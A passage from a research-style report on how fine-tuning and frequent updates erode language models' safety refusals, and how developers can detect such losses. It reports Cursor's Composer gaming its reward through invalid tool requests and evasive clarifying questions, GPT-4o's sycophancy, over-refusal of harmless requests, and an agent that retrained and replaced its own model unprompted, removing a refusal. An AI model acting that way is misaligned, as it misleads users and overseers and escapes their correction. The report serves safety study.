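A developer without the original safety examples could instead remove the most damaging examples from the new data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these examples by gradient size. An example's gradient is large when a small change to the weights would greatly change the loss on it.

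They first fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions and answers. They chose the examples with the largest gradients, examples with gradients near the median, or a random selection. The compliance rate of Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion weights, rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with gradients near the median. For Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights, it rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, respectively.

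The damaging examples mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with moderate gradients and 201.7 for those with the smallest. Many were classification tasks or questions about a given text, and their subjects were not unusual. Bach and colleagues argue that chat models usually give long answers, so training them to give short ones requires a large change.

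Gradient size may partly be a proxy for answer length. If the loss is averaged over the tokens in an answer, a short answer has fewer token gradients to cancel each other out, so its overall gradient tends to be larger. Filtering by length alone would test whether calculating the gradients adds anything.

The results from *Unforgotten Safety* also suggest that short answers are not always the main danger. Training on film review classification, which requires only a brief label, raised compliance to 6.2%, while training on mathematics problems, which require worked solutions, raised it to 66.0%. The models in that study had little chat training apart from the safety examples, so short answers may have differed less from their usual style. Alternatively, worked solutions may teach a model to carry out requests at length, which would fit Qi and colleagues' second explanation.

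Bach and colleagues also found some evidence of rebound. Their experiment used harmless data, unlike Ji and colleagues'. After training on examples with large gradients, the models' output probabilities were closer to those of the pretrained models, and further from those of the original chat models, than after training on examples with moderate gradients. For Llama 3.1, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 with large gradients and 0.68 with moderate ones, while the divergence from the chat model was 0.14 and 0.06, respectively. But when they compared the gradients directly with the direction back to the pretrained weights, they found a modest relationship, which appeared in different parts of the last layer in the two models.

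Their filter works on each batch of training data. It discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, calculates the gradients of the rest, and keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, which make up a fifth of the original batch. They tested it on three models, each trained in turn on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives compliance rates, averaged over the four stages of training and three runs.

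| Method | Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA (separate directions for each task) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

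The comparison with random selection separates the effect of choosing examples from the effect of using fewer of them. On Qwen2.5, random selection lowered compliance by 5.6 points, and choosing examples with moderate gradients lowered it by another 20.9. On Llama 3.1, the two effects were about equal. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals best, but it lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

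Filtering by moderate gradients did little harm to learning. Average performance on the tasks rose by 1.8 points on Qwen2.5 and 3.9 on Qwen3, and barely changed on Llama 3.1. Qwen3 also forgot much less of its earlier tasks, losing 4.3 points instead of 18.5. But training with the filter required about 51% more computation. Although the filter reduced the loss of refusals, the two larger models still complied with several times as many harmful requests as they had originally.

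Limiting the size of each update was much less effective. When Bach and colleagues capped the gradients on Qwen2.5, compliance fell only to 31.2%, so the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates. The KL penalty's weak results also fit the earlier finding that keeping a model close to its old behaviour on one kind of prompt may not protect its behaviour on another.

EWC again gave mixed results. Bach and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 show a slight improvement in safety, from 44.2% to 40.2%, although they write that EWC worsened it. EWC worsened safety on HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, where compliance was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The moderate-gradient filter reduced compliance on HarmBench to 5.0%.

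Harmless fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests to 10% or 40%, and rarely close to 100%. These partial losses are harder to explain if the basin has one sharp edge. Each request may instead have its own sharp edge at a different distance, so the average refusal rate over hundreds of requests would fall gradually. A test would then give some warning if it included the requests that fail first.

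### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Reinforcement learning might protect refusals because it often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model only for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics or coding problems. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. The models became better at reasoning, and their safety stayed the same or improved.

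Other developers trained the supervised models in this study on different data. The study is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can preserve refusals than that it preserves them better than supervised training does.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, based on their training objective, which rewards correct answers and penalises KL divergence from the starting model. In the model that best meets this objective, the probability of each kind of answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(*g*/β) and then rescaled, where *g* is the chance that such an answer is correct and β is the strength of the penalty. If no answer to a harmful request is rewarded, *g* is 0 for all of them, every probability is multiplied by 1, and the model refuses as often as before. More generally, safety changes only if safe and unsafe answers to a prompt differ in how likely they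 are to be rewarded.

But this argument treats each prompt separately, as if training could change a model's answers to mathematics problems without affecting its other answers. Real networks use the same weights for all prompts. The proof shows that the reward does not directly push a model to stop refusing, but it does not show that refusals will survive the weight changes. A second result, an upper bound on the damage, is also weak. If two kinds of answer were equally likely before training, and training moved nearly all the probability to one of them, the bound would allow safety to change by almost its full range.

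Reinforcement learning does not always protect refusals. Cho and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which safety eroded under reinforcement learning, alone or combined with supervised training. Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments are more encouraging. Their prior tasks included two safety data sets, and GRPO kept the average across the prior tasks almost level. But an average can hide a loss on one of its parts, as Kumar and colleagues found with image models.

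The evidence on model size is also mixed. Peng and colleagues found a wider safety basin in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights than in one with 7 billion. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights and found that the larger ones lost their safety faster at first when trained on unsafe answers. Both results could be true, because the first concerns random movement of the weights and the second concerns training that directly opposes refusals. Neither experiment used harmless training data. Bach and colleagues did use harmless data, and their smallest model lost the fewest refusals, but their three models also differed in design and safety training. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems.

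### Certifying an update before it happens

All of these methods require a developer to test the model again after each update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates in advance a region of weights in which a chosen behaviour is certain to meet a requirement, so the guarantee still holds after any update that stays in the region. This could address the problem raised in *In-Cell Learning*, that a model's evaluations no longer apply once its weights change.

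The developer first chooses a behaviour and a minimum score, such as 90% accuracy on an old task. The original model must already reach this score. The method then sets a lower and an upper limit for every weight, which form a box around the original weights.

The next step is to find the worst score any weights in the box could produce. Nobody can test every combination, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of possible values one layer at a time. Suppose the two-weight network starts at (1, 1) and both weights may vary between 0.9 and 1.1. For an input of 1, the hidden value is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the output is between 0.81 and 1.21. If the output must be within 0.25 of the right answer, 1, every pair of weights in the box meets the requirement. A box from 0.8 to 1.2 would allow outputs from 0.64 to 1.44, so the method could not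 certify it.

An optimisation program searches for the largest box it can certify. It alternates between widening the box's limits and adjusting a penalty, which rises when the worst-case score fails the requirement. Gradient methods cannot use accuracy directly because it changes in jumps, so the program uses a smooth substitute and then checks the final box using true accuracy.

Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as each weight that leaves the box is reset to its nearest limit. If an update moved the two-weight network to (2, 0.5), this step would reset the weights to (1.1, 0.9), which give an output of 0.99. For several old tasks, the method calculates a box for each and keeps the weights in the region where all the boxes overlap.

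The box rules out many harmless movements. The weights (2, 0.5) solve task A perfectly, but any box that contains both them and (1, 1) also contains (2, 1), which doubles the input and so violates the requirement. Like EWC, the method constrains each weight separately, so it cannot match a curved set of solutions.

The certificate must also account for the limited number of test examples. Suppose the worst-case error over the box is 5% on 1,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2*N*)), where *N* is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. For β = 0.05 the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true error is below 8.9%. With only 100 examples, the margin would be 12.2 points. The margin is valid only if the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the cases the certificate covers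 and were not used to choose the box.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on much smaller problems than updating a chatbot:

- **Handwritten digits:** a network with two small convolutional layers and one output layer, in which all the weights could change.
- **Photographs:** ResNet-18, in which only the final classifier changed after the first task.
- **Text:** a single layer that detected hate speech or judged the sentiment of a review, using numerical summaries of the text from language models whose own weights stayed fixed.

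The method was often competitive with EWC and LwF, and it gave useful guarantees on the old text-classification tasks. But a guarantee can leave the model little room to learn. In a two-task digit experiment, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some of that task's data in advance to decide which weights needed room to move, and froze the other 82.5%. Developers cannot always do this, because they often do not know what future updates will require. Larger boxes did not necessarily help either, because the program tended to widen the limits on weights that had little effect on the output.

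Useful guarantees are even harder to get for deep networks, because the calculated range of outputs usually widens with every layer, even if no actual choice of weights would produce such extreme outputs. To keep the final range narrow, the program may have to leave the weights in the early layers almost unchanged. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees for large models will therefore need careful design.

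They certified classification accuracy and did not test refusals. Refusals are harder to certify because a language model generates them token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it. A developer would also need an exact rule for which answers count as refusals.

Even a certificate for refusals would cover only the average refusal rate over a particular set of requests. A model certified to refuse at least 95% of them could still comply with every request in a category that makes up 4% of the set. The certificate would also not apply to kinds of attack that the set does not represent.

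## Updates to models in service and why a loss can go unnoticed

Developers cannot yet certify an update to a large language model in advance, so they test each new version before releasing it. These tests detect a loss only if they cover the affected behaviour and use enough prompts to measure it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

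OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

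The new model's results generally looked good on the standard tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

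One of the trial's measures was the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward trained the model to improve. A model that won approval through flattery would do well in both the training and the trial, so it was hard to tell from the trial whether a model was more helpful or just more flattering. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but also asks what such tests would have shown and whether going back to the old version solved the problem.

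OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems like this even when user trials look good.

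It is doubtful whether this was forgetting. OpenAI says that each update involves new post-training, which it describes as starting from a pre-trained base model. If the April update was trained that way, its weights did not continue from those of the previous GPT-4o, so it could not have forgotten that version's restraint and would have learned different behaviour from different rewards. If it did continue from the earlier weights, the new reward would still have taught it a new habit, though training might also have eroded an old one. OpenAI does not report a test that separates these possibilities.

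### Cursor's updates to Composer

Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce about 34 new versions of Composer a week if every cycle ended in a release. Cursor's tests before each release include a benchmark called CursorBench. Jackson and colleagues also report that in trials on live users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%.

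But Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. It often uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool requests. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures would not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

The second habit was harder to recognise as a fault, because asking a clarifying question is often the right thing to do. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it was not penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses that included an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

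A measure like the persistence of edits can improve while this is happening. Suppose a model makes 90 edits in response to 100 requests and users keep 63 of them, or 70%. If it learns to avoid 20 of the riskier edits, users might keep 56 of the remaining 70, or 80%. The score rises by ten points, but users end up with seven fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they calculate persistence as a share of the edits made.

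Both habits were new behaviours that Composer learned from the reward, and it could presumably still write the edits it was avoiding. Jackson and colleagues do not report the loss of any old skill, but CursorBench is the only test they name, and they do not mention testing refusals. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, and the company may have changed its checks.

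### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

An earlier dispute shows how hard it can be to tell a change in behaviour from a loss of ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. Some of their results for GPT-4 were:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
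| Code that passed its tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions answered through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly (lower is safer) | 21% | 5% |

The code results are the clearest example of changed behaviour. More of the June version's code was correct, but the model put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. Most of GPT-4's answers would therefore have failed in software that ran them directly.

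The study's first version tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They argued that neither version could really do the task, so the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

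The revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites, suggests that this reply was slightly overstated. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, so the March version's 84.0% was well above guessing. The disagreement probably arose because the two groups tested different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About four-fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could probably recognise many of these as composite.

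Asking the earlier version to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the same request, and its answers averaged four characters instead of 638. It had stopped using a procedure that helped, but it may still have been able to carry it out. Testing that would require a prompt that got it to write out the steps. We also can't call the change weight drift with any confidence, because OpenAI did not disclose how it made the June version.

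Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that models gain capabilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly brings them out or suppresses them. We should therefore expect capabilities to stay fairly constant between updates while behaviour varies. If a model gets worse at arithmetic after an update, a better prompt may recover the skill. Their argument is much less reassuring about refusals, because refusing is itself a behaviour. If a model can still recognise a harmful request but complies anyway, its safety training has failed.

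### Losses outside the usual benchmarks

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, tried to measure the changes that ordinary benchmarks miss. They adapted 28 existing benchmarks into a set of about 19,300 test items and 52 measures, which they sorted into three groups:

- **What a model can do:** knowledge, reasoning, use of a given text, truthfulness, and how well these hold up when the wording, subject or language changes.
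- **What it does by default:** which requests it refuses, how much it covers, and how long and heavily formatted its answers are.
- **How reliably it carries out instructions:** following a required format, using tools, citing sources, and keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation.

They trained seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical data. They used supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples or direct preference optimization (DPO) on 126,000. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They report all results as percentage changes from the original model's score.

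After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who looked only at those two benchmarks would have missed the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning on legal data changed the families in different ways:

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
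| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

For Llama, the fall in knowledge was the smallest of these changes, and its performance in other languages fell by 29.4%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Refusals changed in both directions. After DPO, the Llama models' scores for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1% and the Qwen models' by 1.1%. After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama and Gemma models more often refused harmless requests that left out some details, and their compliance with these fell by 17.5% and 54.9%, respectively. A single refusal rate over all requests could hide both problems, because more refusals of harmless requests would offset fewer refusals of unsafe ones.

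Some of these changes are not really losses. A lawyer may prefer a shorter answer, and Thede and colleagues accept that whether a change is harmful can depend on the application. This makes averages over all the measures harder to interpret than the individual results. Even so, under matched training conditions, the average fall was much smaller with DPO (2.7%) than with supervised fine-tuning (12.7%).

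None of the remedies tested removed the problem. Replacing the legal data with general instructions helped some abilities, harmed others, and made the model worse at refusing unsafe requests. LoRA reduced the losses only when it also reduced what the model learned about law.

### How many prompts a test needs

A test that covers the right behaviour can still miss a fall if it has too few prompts. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and an update lowers this to 97%. The developer tests each version on a separate random sample, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and only a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

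*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates, as (1.96 + 0.84)². The bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, which is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039. Dividing by 0.02² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 765 prompts. A test with 330 prompts, the number of harmful instructions that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used, would detect the fall a little less than half the time.

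The formula divides by the square of the difference, so smaller falls take far more prompts to detect. Detecting a fall from 99.0% to 98.9% takes about 163,000 prompts per version. A fall that small can still matter for a widely used model, because a service that received a million harmful requests a day would comply with 1,000 more of them.

Developers can do better by giving both versions the same prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical test from 1947 that ignores every prompt on which the two versions get the same result. If neither version is better, each remaining prompt is equally likely to favour either one, and the test measures how unlikely the actual split would be in that case.

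In 2023, the March version of GPT-3.5 directly answered 2 of 100 sensitive questions and the June version answered 8. If the June version answered the same two and six more, all six changes were in one direction, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it answered eight others and neither of those two, the changes split eight to two, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time. We can't tell from the totals which happened, so a developer needs to keep the result for every prompt.

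Pairing helps most when an update changes few answers. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 harmful requests, three change from refusal to compliance and two change the other way. The refusal rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, and detecting this takes about 39,000 prompts with pairing and 163,000 without it.

A few changed answers are normal even when the weights have not moved. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model again, or ran it on different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes come from rounding, because computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. None of these runs was significantly worse than the original. The total number of changed answers is therefore a poor sign of a loss, and it is more useful to compare how many became wrong with how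 many became right. With about 20,000 questions, their method detected a 0.3 percentage point fall in accuracy in a compressed model with 70 billion weights.

They also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to change. On MMLU-Pro, they ran the original model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the changes that one form of compression caused. Doing the same with refusals would be risky, because the other 14% of changes were on the dropped questions, and a developer would most want to notice a change on requests that the old model always refused.

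A fall in the average may also come from one kind of request. If there are 20 equally common categories of harmful request and refusals fall from 99% to 59% in just one, the overall rate falls from 99% to 97%. With 765 prompts, that category would contain about 38, and the new model would refuse only about 22 of them. Checking each category separately would make the loss obvious. Checking many categories produces more false alarms, though, so Kübler and colleagues use simulations to work out how large the biggest fall would usually be by chance.

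### Small losses that add up

Twenty updates that each lowered a model's refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points would take it from 99% to 97%, tripling the number of harmful requests the model complies with. If the developer compared each version only with the one before it, using 765 prompts, the test would flag the first fall about 4% of the time. It would also flag an update that changed nothing 2.5% of the time, so an alarm would be very weak evidence that refusals had declined. Comparing the twentieth update with the original version would detect the total fall 80% of the time with the same number of prompts.

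Medical researchers call this problem "bio-creep", and it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses disease. They measured the share of ill patients that the software identified and the share of healthy patients that it cleared. To be approved, an update had to be better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

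Feng and colleagues simulated a series of proposed updates, each 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching places each time. Every update met the requirement when compared with the version before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Software that started at 90% on both would be at 77.5% after 20 updates. When each proposal was compared only with the last approved version, the software steadily got worse. Comparing each proposal with every version approved so far limited the decline.

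Using only the original version as a reference has a different weakness, which is that the software can lose all its later gains and still look acceptable. In a second simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. For this reason, the policy that compared them with the original did about as badly as approving everything. A developer therefore needs a fixed reference to protect the original standard, and should add another when a later version is clearly better.

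Frequent updates make the choice of reference more important. If Cursor tested 34 unchanged checkpoints a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would get one or two false alarms on average. A developer could avoid them by ignoring small falls in test scores, but would then miss more real ones. A long run of good results is weak reassurance if the safety basin has a sharp edge, so an unusually large KL divergence from the reference version would still be a reason to test more widely.

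Unwanted habits can build up in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a habit of using goblin metaphors that "crept in subtly" over several generations of models, with no drop in a test score to reveal it. OpenAI traced it to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally given high rewards for metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

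This was a new and mostly harmless behaviour, and no old skill is known to have suffered. But a fixed reference version would not have revealed it unless someone had also counted mentions of goblins.

### What saved checkpoints can recover

A developer that saves checkpoints can restore old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and can also run new tests on old versions. If a company first thinks of testing for sycophancy after a bad release, it can test every checkpoint it has kept to find out when the behaviour began. Its old test reports would not show this, because they cover only what the company tested for at the time.

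If developers test every update on the same prompts, they may end up choosing changes that do well on those prompts in particular. Keeping the reference version in working order also lets them write new prompts and compare it with the updated version on those.

Storage need not prevent keeping old versions of a model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a new version every five hours for a year would take about 245 terabytes. Storing that much would cost around $6,000 a month at the price that Cho, Moon and colleagues quote.

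When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it also gave up that version's fresher data. A developer can try to keep some of an update's improvements by blending the old and new weights. When Thede and colleagues did this with their legal models, using a larger share of the original weights reduced both the losses and the improvement on legal tasks.

Restoring the old weights may not reproduce every old answer, because changes in hardware and software can alter some answers. The safety filters, system prompt and stored notes may also have changed, and a copy of the weights doesn't include them. Restoring the weights also can't undo the effects of advice that users have already followed, or replace copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

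A checkpoint also cannot restore a behaviour that the model had lost before the checkpoint was saved. And a developer will only look for the earlier version if they know an update took place. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which an AI agent doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to. In the experiments, such retraining removed a learned refusal.
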